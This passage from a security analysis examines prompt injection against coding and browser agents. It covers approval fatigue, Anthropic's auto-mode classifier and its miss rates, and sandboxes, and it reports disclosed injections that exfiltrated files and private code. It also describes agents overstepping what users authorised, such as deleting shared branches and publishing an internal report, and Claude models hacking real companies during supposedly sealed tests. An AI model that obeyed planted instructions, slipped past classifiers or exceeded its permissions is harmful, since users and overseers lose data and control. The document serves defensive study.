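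Li and colleagues measured trust beforehand on a five-point scale. People who later noticed an attack averaged 3.68, compared with 3.96 for those who didn't. The 193 participants who had already had a bad experience with AI scored 3.65, and the other 110 scored 4.30. A more robust model would give its users fewer bad experiences, so it could plausibly raise their trust and lower their vigilance. These results are the most direct support for the worry in any of these experiments, but they are correlations, and the difference in trust between those who noticed an attack and those who didn't is small.

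Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked software practitioners about their own habits, interviewing 18 between June and August 2026 and then surveying 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 31.8% said they supervise an agent less once it has performed reliably. 57.0% said they were more willing to grant permission when they trusted the tool or its vendor.

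Interviewees described a mix of these causes. One practitioner worried about permissions at first, but the agent kept making similar requests, and "after that, I stopped caring". Another had three hours to deliver something, read none of the code, and shipped it once it worked. Others relaxed after an agent had done well several times. Survey respondents could choose more than one answer, so the survey shows that fatigue and trust both occur, but not how much each contributes. An approval is recorded the same way whether the person was bored or convinced, so Salerno and colleagues warn against software that treats repeated approvals as a lasting preference.

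Self-reports also make people seem more careful than they are. In the same survey, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, which is hard to reconcile with what Anthropic's testers did. The questions were also about trust in general, and someone who has watched an agent write good code for a month has learned a lot about its competence but very little about how it would respond to a malicious web page.

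The survey also contains evidence against the worst version of the worry, that trust in agents removes every limit people place on them. Most respondents (61.7%) said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56.1% would never give it full administrative control of a machine. A larger share, 82.2%, were more willing to grant permission in an isolated environment. Three interviewees paid less attention because the agent ran in a sandbox. They relied on isolation instead of confirmation, which is a good trade if the sandbox is sound.

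Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that developers also tended to trust an agent when the work was unfamiliar, because they had no way to judge it. The finding comes from interviews with 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. One developer had shipped a feature in a programming language that they hadn't known a month earlier. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. They set limits and agreed a plan with it beforehand, then checked the result afterwards, often by running tests or skimming the changes.

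That kind of trust is unrelated to resistance to injection, but it might be related to capability. As agents take on work that their users don't understand, more approvals will come from people who can't tell whether they should approve. The developers' shortcuts would also miss many injections, since code can pass every test even if the agent has sent a password to a stranger. One participant experimented with agents in a sandbox because nobody could be certain how they would behave. A more dependable model might remove that motive for isolation, though one interview shows only that the motive exists. These interviews, like Salerno and colleagues', can show that fatigue or trust has an effect but can't measure its size.

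Incident reports point more towards fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, which the researchers attribute to the prospect of answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, with some overlap, the prompt didn't make clear what the action would do. For example, a request to run a setup script doesn't show the script's contents. However, reports of harm can't show how often prompts prevented it.

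Some agents give users little control over which actions need approval. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. They found no way to set permissions for the remote browser in ChatGPT's agent mode, which opened Gmail without asking. The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking even though they had set it to "Needs approval", and they could prevent this only by blocking the tool. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, let users turn its automatic reviewer on or off only for all tools at once.

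Michael and Roesner conclude that commercial agents tend to offer either constant prompts or an opaque automatic reviewer, and that the prompts can create an appearance of control. Many academic proposals do better on some points. For instance, twelve enforce permissions without relying on an AI's judgement, but none combines this with little work for the user and formally defined rules. The study examined designs, so it can't detect fatigue or trust. It does show that someone may stop confirming actions without forming any opinion about the model.

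A robust model could also make people careless without changing what they believe about it. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a person who approves everything is right 99.9% of the time and gets almost no practice at saying no. None of these studies varied the model's actual or perceived robustness, so they can't show whether better resistance to injection makes people approve more requests.

### Asking less often and about the right things

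There is better evidence for changing what confirmation prompts contain than for showing fewer of them. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands even early in a session. When Yan's automated reviewer cut the number of prompts from 18 to 10, people approved slightly more overreach.

Hossain and colleagues tested four prompt designs on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 per design. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests. The simplest prompt gave a short description of the action, and the next added its exact details. The third added the user's original instructions and a full log of what the agent had done. The last contained the same facts as the third but joined them into a statement of what the action would do. In the invoice example, the user read that the attachment came from the raw invoice rows.

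| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Better information more than halved unsafe approvals and slightly reduced safe ones. The benefit of the final step, the consequence statement, is less certain. After adjustment, it reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the full log, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Each person made only 12 decisions, so the study also can't show whether people would still read the statement after 50 prompts.

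A rough calculation shows how much it matters which actions software asks about. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful. At the speed and accuracy that Hossain and colleagues recorded for the short description, a person would spend about ten hours on prompts for each harmful action they stopped. With the consequence statement, they would spend about 12 hours but stop more of the harmful actions. If software asked only about the riskiest actions, so that one request in 20 was harmful, the consequence statement would take about 15 minutes per harmful action stopped. The real figures would probably be worse, because people are likely to be less alert when far fewer than half the requests are attacks.

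However, software that can pick out the right actions may not need a person to confirm them. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues let the monitor behind their prompts block actions by itself, and unsafe effects fell from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent. A person is still useful when the rules don't settle whether to allow an action, as when Bob really has changed his email address.

*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for timing confirmations to minimise the total time a task is expected to take, including the time to find and redo mistakes. In a test with 48 people, the method shortened tasks by 13.54% compared with checking only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred it. The time saved came mostly from catching early mistakes. When the mistake came late, the extra checks made the task slightly slower.

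The method asks for confirmation less often as the agent becomes more reliable, which makes sense for the ordinary errors in the test, such as failing to replace an item that was out of stock. If each step is right 90% of the time, an agent completes a ten-step task correctly about 35% of the time. At 99% per step, it does so about 90% of the time, so there is much less to check. But a long run of correct steps is weak evidence of what the agent will do when it first meets a hostile page. If such a scheduler were used as a defence against injection, it would automatically replace confirmations with trust in the agent's reliability, which is the substitution that critics of robust models worry about. It would be safer to ask whenever the agent is about to do something serious, such as sending private data to a new recipient, however well it has behaved so far.

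It may be better to ask users to confirm plans than single actions. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its individual permission requests. They are probably objecting to Claude's approach to the work, not looking for attacks, but they do seem to read the plans. However, an ordinary agent can read a malicious page after the user has approved its plan, and then depart from the plan.

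In a design like CaMeL, content the agent reads later can't add steps to the plan, so the user's approval would be a stronger safeguard. The user could check the plan once and see another prompt only when a policy was about to be broken. The software would have to show the plan in words the user understands, and the user would still have to read the few remaining prompts. None of these experiments tested user approval in such a design.

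## Records of deployed products: which safeguards were dropped, kept or never adopted

When Anthropic published its experiment on human review in August 2026, it had spent ten months reducing the number of permission prompts in Claude Code, its coding agent. It began this effort before most of the improvement in models' resistance to prompt injection, and it first offered a sandbox in place of the prompts. The change therefore fits only partly with the prediction, made by critics of robust models, that safeguards would weaken as models became harder to fool. Over the same period, OpenAI and Google added new limits to their agents, but almost no one adopted the strictest designs, such as CaMeL.

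### How Claude Code came to ask less often

Claude Code runs on the user's computer. At launch, it could read files freely but needed approval to change a file, run a command or use the network. Anthropic reports that approval fatigue appeared within weeks.

Anthropic responded first with isolation. *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) announced an optional sandbox that October. Inside it, commands can change files only in the working folder and connect only to approved servers. The operating system enforces these limits, even on programs that a command starts. A hijacked agent might still read a private key elsewhere on the computer, but it couldn't send the key to the attacker's server. Commands that stay within the limits need no approval, which cut permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use. So the company replaced much of its human confirmation with firmer isolation because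 people were tired of the prompts.

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the sandbox is safe but high-maintenance, because users must configure each new capability and anything that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. Users could also avoid permission prompts with the --dangerously-skip-permissions setting, which turns off nearly all the checks. Anthropic considers this setting unsafe in most situations.

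Anthropic designed auto mode as a compromise and released a preview to Team customers in March 2026. In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the company presented the mode as a safer alternative to skipping the checks but still recommended using it in isolated environments.

On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. In late October, Anthropic began extending it to most of its other apps on those plans. By late November, according to Anthropic's documentation, interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code started in auto mode on every plan. Users who had chosen another mode kept it.

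Claude Code sessions still start in manual mode at organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law. Automated runs with nobody present also start in manual mode, and in these Claude Code refuses any action that needs approval unless the developer has set up something to approve it. Manual mode is only the default in both cases, and auto mode remains available.

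### The two layers of auto mode

Suppose an agent opens a file in which an attacker has written an instruction to send the user's passwords to a website. A probe scans the text before it reaches the agent and adds a warning if the text looks like an attempt to hijack the agent. If the agent still tries to obey the instruction, a classifier examines its command before the command runs.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the file or the agent's explanations of its actions. The attacker's text therefore can't reach the classifier directly, and the agent's explanations can't affect the classifier's decision. Since the user never asked to send passwords anywhere, the classifier should block the command.

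The agent can read files and edit those inside the project without a check by the classifier, because the user can review the edits later. Most other actions first go through a fast filter that errs towards blocking, and a slower step that reasons about the action reconsiders any that the filter flags. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

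Anthropic published these error rates for an early version:

| Test set | Error | Fast filter alone | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions from Anthropic staff's sessions | Wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An overeager action goes beyond what the user authorised. In one case, a user asked the agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of the code), and it started deleting branches on the shared server. The sample had only 52 examples, so the true miss rate for such actions could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to.

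The slower step cut false alarms from about 850 to about 40 per 10,000 ordinary actions, but it more than doubled the share of overeager actions that got through. Anthropic could have kept the stricter filter and accepted more interruptions. The looser setting suits a product meant to reduce interruptions, so Anthropic could have chosen it whatever it believed about how well the model resists injection.

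Anthropic tuned the classifier mainly to catch overeager behaviour and honest mistakes, for which it had real examples, rather than prompt injection. It later described three blocked actions from its own use, none of which involved an attacker. In one, Claude tried to publish an internal report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to the company's drive had failed.

Anthropic wrote at the time that a 17% miss rate was a substantial improvement for people who skipped all checks, but arguably a step backwards for people who reviewed every action carefully. It intended auto mode for people who skipped checks and for tasks that didn't justify careful review. Five months later, it made auto mode the default for careful reviewers too. By then it had strengthened the classifier and had evidence that few people review carefully.

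### What users were already doing

Much of that evidence came from usage data. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved roughly 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. In August it reported 97%, which means the share refused had fallen by more than half, from about 7% to 3%. Users may have become less careful, but better models may also have proposed fewer actions worth refusing. Anthropic thinks most of the prompts were for safe, routine commands.

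Many users had also chosen to see fewer approval prompts. As of June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let certain shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) run without approval. Five per cent allowed every command. Another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is almost as permissive, because a Python program can delete files or send data over the network. The share of users with such rules was growing by about one percentage point a week, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed.

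Opus 5 came out in July, so its resistance to injection can't explain figures from June. Earlier Claude models already resisted many attacks, so growing trust in them could have contributed to those figures, but nobody can tell how much without the same figures from a time when the models were weaker.

The usage data also suggest that auto mode removes a safeguard for some users but adds one for others. It suspends the broadest permission rules, so if a user had let every Python program run, a classifier now checks those programs. Someone who never changed the settings and read each prompt carefully loses that protection unless they switch back to manual mode. People who had set Claude Code to bypass the checks keep that setting unless they accept an invitation to change it.

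According to Anthropic, experienced users let Claude Code act without approval about twice as often as new users do, but they also interrupt it more often while it works. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching for trouble. That could be reasonable when the danger is a visible mistake, but users have much less time to interrupt an injected command that sends a file away in a second.

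Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Among sessions in which a person approved the actions, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode.

This comparison favours auto mode, but users chose their own mode, possibly based on the work they were doing. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions rather than all sessions. If the monitoring flagged a larger share of harmless sessions in auto mode, auto mode would look safer than it was.

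### Confidence, fatigue and productivity

Two Anthropic employees have expressed confidence in the company's defences, but neither gave the model's own resistance as the reason for the new default. Shortly before the default changed, Cat Wu told Willison in a public conversation that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". She was answering a question about how Anthropic runs Claude Code safely, and her answer covered auto mode as a whole. When Opus 5 came out, Boris Cherny praised it as "our least prompt injectable model yet" (Willison, 2026).

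Fatigue and productivity appear earlier and more consistently in the record. When Anthropic introduced the sandbox in October 2025, explained auto mode in the spring, and changed the default in August, it said each time that constant approvals slowed work down or wore users out. In August it also reported that Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode shipped about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code), and it presented auto mode as a way to leave models such as Opus 5 working for hours. Those customers chose auto mode, so the 25% increase may be partly due to the kind of teams they were.

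Confidence became prominent in the summer of 2026, when Anthropic made auto mode the default. Fatigue and productivity probably explain why the company built auto mode, and confidence may help explain why it was willing to turn the mode on for people who hadn't asked for it. Even then, Anthropic set out to show that auto mode was at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts, which its own experiment found to be a low standard.

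Developments at OpenAI support this reading. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, studied the source code of eleven coding agents as it stood in July 2026. They found that OpenAI's Codex has a language model called Guardian that reviews actions that would otherwise need the user's approval. OpenAI built Guardian even though its models had done worse than Anthropic's in most of the attack tests that compared them, so a company can evidently want fewer approval prompts without having an exceptionally robust model.

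Customers also give various reasons for using auto mode. Vorwerck (2026) interviewed staff at three companies for Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*. Kai Zhou, an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, didn't want to "sit there and click approve all the time". Before auto mode came out, he had started building a similar tool that approved the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, did cite protection against prompt injection, but as a reason to prefer auto mode to running with no checks.

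All three companies kept other limits. Nuro's engineers forbid the most dangerous commands outright. Gusto routes the agent's connections to other services through a proxy that restricts its tools, and Kunsman still checks each action when he works on live infrastructure. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. These accounts show that a deployer can adopt auto mode without abandoning isolation, but Anthropic was using these customers to promote auto mode, so the accounts don't show how many deployers do this.

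Anthropic kept some human confirmation in its browser extension too. Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork* describes a setting that lets Claude submit forms and send messages after an automatic check. Claude still asks the user before certain costly or irreversible actions, such as making a purchase or sharing personal data.

### Sandboxes: built in, optional or absent

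Capability restriction varies widely among coding agents. Barbaste and colleagues found that Codex and Google's Gemini CLI have native sandboxes for Linux, macOS and Windows, while Claude Code has an optional one. Mistral Vibe, OpenCode, Pi and Hermes have no native sandbox, though users can run Hermes's commands in separate environments, such as containers.

Project size doesn't explain which developers build a sandbox, even though one takes thousands of lines of code. Hermes and OpenCode each have more than half a million lines, but their developers put their effort into other protections, such as scanning for injections or analysing each command before it runs. Pi's developers rejected a built-in sandbox on principle, arguing in their documentation that a partial one "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". They also say that Pi can't be protected against instructions planted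 in the files it loads for context, so they weren't relying on the model to resist injection.

OpenAI and Google train their own models and built the most complete sandboxes, while several projects that use other companies' models have none. This is evidence against the idea that confidence in training explains these choices, because the companies that train models might then be expected to neglect sandboxes the most. But Anthropic fits the idea better, since its models did best in most of the attack tests and it left its sandbox optional. Mistral also trains its own models and built no sandbox, but four companies are too few to show a pattern.

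Changes over time are more informative. In April, Barbaste and colleagues described Codex's safety as a combination of fixed rules and a sandbox. By July, Codex also had Guardian, which uses a classifier to approve actions, and a way for users' own programs to block actions. OpenAI kept the sandbox when it added these, so classifier approval did not replace isolation.

An agent may have a sandbox that few people use. A practitioner at the security company Sophos warns in SC Media that most agents leave their sandboxes off by default. In Claude Code, the built-in sandbox covers shell commands but not the file tools or connected services. According to Anthropic's documentation from May 2026, if the sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs the commands without it. A deployer could therefore wrongly believe that an agent is isolated.

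Anthropic's advice about isolation has also softened. In March, it recommended isolated environments for auto mode. In May, it described auto mode as one layer of defence inside a sandbox, "not a substitute for one". By mid-November, Anthropic said in its documentation that isolation still added protection to unattended runs but that, unlike bypassing the checks, auto mode didn't require it.

The three statements are compatible, but their emphasis shifted as auto mode spread, and a busy deployer could easily read the latest one as permission to leave out isolation. In the public record, this shift comes closest to a company relaxing its advice on isolation because another defence had improved. But that defence combines a classifier with a model, so the shift provides little evidence about the effect of training alone.

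Anthropic's other products suggest that confidence in its models' resistance to injection isn't the main explanation. When Claude Code runs in Anthropic's cloud, each session gets an isolated virtual machine with restricted network access, and the token that gives access to the user's GitHub account stays outside that machine. Cowork also runs code in a virtual machine, but the rest of the agent runs directly on the user's computer. The same family of models powers all of these products, so the models' resistance can't account for the difference in isolation.

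The difference seems to depend on who has to set up the isolation and who supervises the agent. Anthropic can set up isolation itself in the cloud, but programmers have to fit it around existing tools on their own computers. Anthropic also says it matches the strength of isolation to the user's ability to oversee the agent. It expects programmers, but not the office workers who use Cowork, to understand a shell command.

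### Limits that OpenAI and Google added

In 2026, OpenAI introduced new limits for cases where training fails. One of them concerns links, because an injected agent can send private data to an attacker by putting it in a web address. As OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains, websites commonly record the addresses visitors request, so the attacker could read the data in the site's records.

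In ChatGPT, a mechanism OpenAI calls Safe Url checks for such outgoing information and blocks it or asks the user. According to OpenAI, the same mechanism covers page visits in the Atlas browser and searches by Deep Research, ChatGPT's tool for long research tasks. Small applications that users build or run inside ChatGPT operate in a sandbox that monitors for unexpected communication.

OpenAI's reasoning runs counter to the worry that training will replace isolation. The company reports that training defeats most of the attacks it sees, but it treats the rest as a reason to add another layer of defense. The most effective attacks had come to resemble the tricks con artists use on people, and one that outside researchers reported in 2025 worked half the time in testing.

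OpenAI compares the agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer gives the worker rules, expects that some customers will still deceive the worker, and caps the refunds. Safe Url is less absolute than a refund cap, because it has to detect the private information and sometimes leaves the decision to the user. But it shows the user exactly what would leave the conversation, and that kind of detail helped people in Hossain and colleagues' experiment.

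OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the stricter Lockdown Mode for organisations in February, and OpenAI extended it to personal accounts in June. In this mode, ChatGPT browses only stored copies of web pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. The mode also turns off Deep Research, file downloads and Agent Mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks on websites.

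Lockdown Mode removes one part of Willison's lethal trifecta, the means of sending data out. It doesn't keep injections away from the model. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, quotes a help page warning that an injection in a stored page or an uploaded file could still affect ChatGPT's answer.

OpenAI says most users don't need Lockdown Mode and recommends it for people such as executives and security teams. This advice implies some confidence in ChatGPT's ordinary protections, but those include sandboxing and link checks as well as training, so the confidence isn't only in the model. Most people will probably never turn the mode on, since it is optional and removes popular features.

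In the same announcement, OpenAI introduced "Elevated Risk" labels for features such as internet access in Codex. It plans to remove each label once security advances have reduced the risk enough for general use. If those advances turn out to be mainly better training, removing the labels would be a documented case of a company dropping a warning about access because its model had become more robust.

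Google planned several layers of defense for Chrome's agent before its general release. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, reports that Google trained its Gemini model on known attacks, but calls a model that reads web pages "inherently vulnerable" to injection. Chrome therefore limits the agent to websites relevant to the task. An agent adding ingredients from a recipe site to a shop's basket, for example, shouldn't be able to reach the user's email. Chrome also asks the user before the agent opens a banking or medical site or signs in with a saved password. Before making a purchase or sending a message, the agent should ask permission or hand the step to the user.

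The first version of these limits used a single list of sites on which the agent could both read and act. It left out the planned second list of sites that the agent could only read. Parker explains that Google wanted to see how the restrictions affected real tasks before tuning them.

Browser agents from several companies still have gaps in their isolation that could let a fooled agent do serious damage. Browsers normally stop one website from reading another's data, under a rule called the same-origin policy. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* reports an attack that stole data across this boundary through Atlas. The researchers found that the conditions for such an attack also exist in Chrome with Gemini, Claude's browser extension and Perplexity's Comet, if an injection succeeds.

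### The designs that almost nobody adopted

Willison described the dual-model pattern in 2023, and Google DeepMind's researchers followed with CaMeL in 2025. In mid-2026, SC Media reported that no mainstream agent software had adopted either, naming Claude Code, Cursor, Hermes, GitHub Copilot's agent and Gemini CLI. It also reported that no version of CaMeL was ready for production use.

Barbaste and colleagues' descriptions of Claude Code, Hermes and Gemini CLI are consistent with that claim. The protections they found were mainly permission rules, classifiers, scanners and sandboxes. Several of the eleven agents can also hand a task to a second agent, which starts with a fresh context and returns only a summary. This divides up work, and any security benefit is incidental. It looks a little like the dual-model pattern, but the second agent usually has its own tools and the main agent reads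 the summary, so an injection could affect either agent.

In 2025, Microsoft researchers proposed FIDES, a design related to CaMeL. It labels data by how trustworthy it is and who may see it, and checks those labels before the agent acts. Publishing such a design evidently doesn't lead a company to use it everywhere, since SC Media's list includes Google's Gemini CLI and the Copilot agent from GitHub, which Microsoft owns.

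Chrome comes closest to adopting CaMeL or the dual-model pattern. Parker says that both partly inspired its User Alignment Critic, a separate model that approves or rejects each action after the main model has proposed it. The critic receives a description of the action but not the web page, so a hostile page can't give it instructions directly. Google Cloud lists the critic among the protections for auto browse, Chrome's agent feature.

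Unlike CaMeL's planner, Chrome's main model reads web pages before choosing its next step, so a hostile page can influence the plan. The critic then checks whether the step serves the user's goal. Like the classifier in auto mode, it decides without seeing the untrusted content and may be wrong.

Both companies have therefore adopted one part of the dual-model pattern, keeping untrusted text away from a model that makes security decisions, but not the harder part, which is planning the work without access to the data.

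Model robustness can't explain why developers ignored the dual-model pattern at first. According to OpenAI, models in 2023 often followed planted instructions if they hadn't been trained on such attacks, so developers had good reason to want a structural defence. The drawbacks of such designs, above all unfinished tasks, are a better explanation. According to SC Media's article, some pilot projects failed because companies had restricted their agents until they were no longer effective.

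Developers' confidence in training may matter more in future. If better models make CaMeL's overhead small, as Peters-Gill and colleagues' results suggest they might, and developers still ignore it, overhead will no longer be a good reason for not using it. Some developers may also have held back earlier because they expected training to solve the problem soon, but a product's release notes wouldn't show that.

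| Measure | Trend to late 2026 | Stated reason | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human confirmation | Claude Code replaced most of it with a classifier by default; browser agents kept it for purchases | Fatigue and productivity | Confidence in the model and classifier |
| Capability restriction | OpenAI and Google added limits; Claude Code's local sandbox stayed optional | Some attacks get past training; sandboxes take effort to configure | Trust in auto mode may make a sandbox seem unnecessary |
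| Dual-model pattern | Rare in full; Chrome and auto mode use part of it | To keep untrusted text away from the model that checks actions | Cost explains the missing part better than confidence |
| Control- and data-flow separation | No mainstream adoption reported by mid-2026 | No production-ready version | Lost tasks and extra computing; possibly an expectation that training would suffice |

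## Incidents and expert advice: what failures and security practitioners say about relying on the model

In January 2026, two days after Anthropic released a preview of Claude Cowork, the security company PromptArmor showed that a malicious file could make the agent send a user's other files to an attacker. Flaws like this show gaps in a product's safeguards, but they give much less evidence about whether the company left those gaps because it trusted its model.

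### Four disclosures

The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch* reports that Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who specialises in prompt injection, found the same weakness in Claude's chat product before Cowork existed. According to PromptArmor, Anthropic acknowledged his report but didn't fix the problem. The sandbox allowed the file upload, and no step required the user's approval. Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model, also leaked customer data in one demonstration.

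Anthropic says the gap arose because it had treated its list of approved destinations as a filter on where data could go, and had overlooked what an attacker could do at an approved destination. It has since added a proxy that accepts only the session's own credentials. The oversight explains the original design, but not why the gap remained after Rehberger's report. Anthropic might have left it open because Opus 4.5 resisted injection better than its rivals, but haste is at least as likely an explanation, since the company built Cowork in about a week and a half.

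In July 2026, Noma Security disclosed a flaw in GitHub's Agentic Workflows, which use AI agents to automate work on software projects. *Prompt Injection Flaw Leaked Private Code via GitHub* (Cross, 2026) reports that an outsider could make the agent leak code from an organisation's private projects. The agent had permission to read every project in the organisation, so the missing measure was capability restriction. GitHub had built in guardrails, and the agent first refused the request but later complied.

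The GitHub case comes closest to showing reliance on the model, because such broad access was safe only as long as the guardrails worked. But the account gives no reason for the broad access. Whoever granted it may have trusted the guardrails or found it convenient to give the agent access to everything.

Another flaw disclosed that month affected Claude's web browsing. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that the researcher Ayush Paul got Claude to reveal a user's name, employer and home town. Anthropic had limited which sites Claude could open, but Claude could still follow links on outside pages. Anthropic told Paul it had already found the problem internally. It eventually stopped Claude from following those links, a form of isolation, rather than waiting for a more resistant model. It may have allowed the links for so long simply because they are useful.

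In the fourth case, training against injection was unlikely to help because the instructions came from the user, whom the model is supposed to obey. During a security exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt. Anthropic reports that Claude sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs, and says a human contractor would have done the same. Limits on Claude's network access and the files it could read would have stopped the leak. Anthropic doesn't say why those limits weren't in place.

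Isolation can also give deployers false confidence. Xakep's *Anthropic исправила проблему обхода песочницы в Claude Code* (2026), an article in a Russian security magazine, describes a flaw that let programs bypass the network limits in Claude Code's sandbox for about five and a half months. Anthropic says it found and fixed the flaw before the researcher Aonan Guan reported it, but Guan objects that the company never warned users. He points out that people with a broken sandbox feel safe, unlike people who know they have no sandbox. A deployer who relaxed other safeguards because of that sandbox would have made the same mistake that critics fear deployers will make with robust models.

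### Why incidents rarely reveal the motive

In all four cases, the limits around the model were missing or too loose. That is true of any harmful injection, because an attack causes damage only if the model obeys and the surrounding system allows the action. Incidents therefore can't show how common such gaps are among deployments where nothing went wrong.

Incident reports will also tend to undercount deployers who gave up isolation because they trusted a robust model. Suppose 100 companies run agents on a weak model without isolation, and another 100 dropped isolation when they adopted a robust model. Each company faces one attack, which succeeds 20% of the time against the weak model and 2% against the robust one. We would expect about 20 incidents in the first group and two in the second. An investigator who read the 22 reports might conclude that few companies had given up isolation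 because of a better model, when half of the 200 had. The second group would still have suffered less harm so far.

Outside researchers also rarely see how a company made its decisions, because they test the finished product. The company usually explains what it fixed, but has little incentive to admit that it trusted its model too much. The best evidence of motive would be a document from before the incident, such as a risk assessment that cited the model's attack success rate as a reason to leave out a sandbox, but none of the four accounts mentions one.

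In September, The Information's *Same Flaw Found in Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot* reported that researchers had found the same weakness in agents from four companies. In attack tests, Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's models differ widely in how well they resist, so confidence in an exceptionally robust model is unlikely to explain why all these companies shipped the flaw.

### Normalization of deviance

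In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, a December 2025 post on his blog Embrace The Red, Rehberger offers a broader explanation of why organisations leave their agents exposed. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined "normalization of deviance" to describe how an organisation comes to treat departures from its own rules as normal.

The usual example is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Hot gas had damaged the seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights, and cold weather made the problem worse. The shuttles had returned safely each time, so managers came to accept the damage. Challenger launched on an unusually cold morning, a seal failed, and all seven crew members died.

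Rehberger argues that companies are making the same mistake with AI agents. They let a model's unreliable output trigger serious actions, and usually nothing bad happens. Over time they lower their guard or end human oversight, because they take the absence of a successful attack as proof of security. Temporary shortcuts become standard practice, and competition and cost-cutting speed this up. He thinks the steady stream of published attacks shows that developers either don't know about the danger or have accepted it.

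A record without incidents can be weak evidence that an agent resists prompt injection. Suppose that one document in 10,000 contains an injection. An agent that obeyed every injection would have a 90% chance of reading 1,000 documents without incident, compared with 99.9% for an agent that resisted 99% of injections. After 20,000 documents, the chances would be about 14% and 98%. A long record without incidents is therefore evidence that the agent is robust, but only against the kinds of attack it has already encountered.

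The comparison with Challenger is imperfect. Every launch put the seals under stress, whereas most agent sessions contain no attack, so a month without incidents is even weaker evidence of safety than a successful flight was. NASA also had standards to drift from, while many companies deploying their first agent have none. Rehberger's argument is therefore a better explanation of why a company might drop isolation than of why it might never adopt it.

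Rehberger's argument also doesn't depend on training. Months without an incident can make people careless whether the model resists attacks or hasn't been attacked. A more robust model would lengthen these periods, but it would also justify some of the confidence they create. Rehberger's examples include vendors that promote agents while warning that those agents might compromise the user's computer. These companies are accepting a known risk, but the examples don't show that better resistance to injection led them to accept more of it.

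### The forecast of a disaster in 2026

Willison (2025) found the essay thought-provoking and wondered whether anyone would care about prompt injection until it caused serious economic harm. A month later, he drew on its argument in *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends* (Willison, 2026) to predict a "Challenger disaster" for the security of coding agents within a year. He included himself among the many people who give these agents almost unlimited access to their computers and feel reassured each time nothing goes wrong. The worst case he imagined was a self-spreading injection that infected programmers' computers and then the software packages they publish.

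He also admitted that he had been predicting a headline-grabbing injection attack every six months, and that it had never happened. By early December 2026, no attack had matched his description, although several serious incidents had come close in some respects.

The case most like his imagined worm came from security exercises that were supposed to have no internet access. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during these exercises. Android Authority's *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* (2026) reports that one model uploaded a malicious package to the public registry of Python software, and 15 systems ran it. Isolation failed because a misunderstanding with an outside evaluator had left the internet connection on, and nobody had planted instructions for the model to find.

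In October, an attacker placed a tampered version of the Claude Code extension on the marketplace run by Cursor, a maker of coding tools. As many as 5,000 users received it, according to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension*. The attack targeted users of a coding agent, but it began with a stolen access key.

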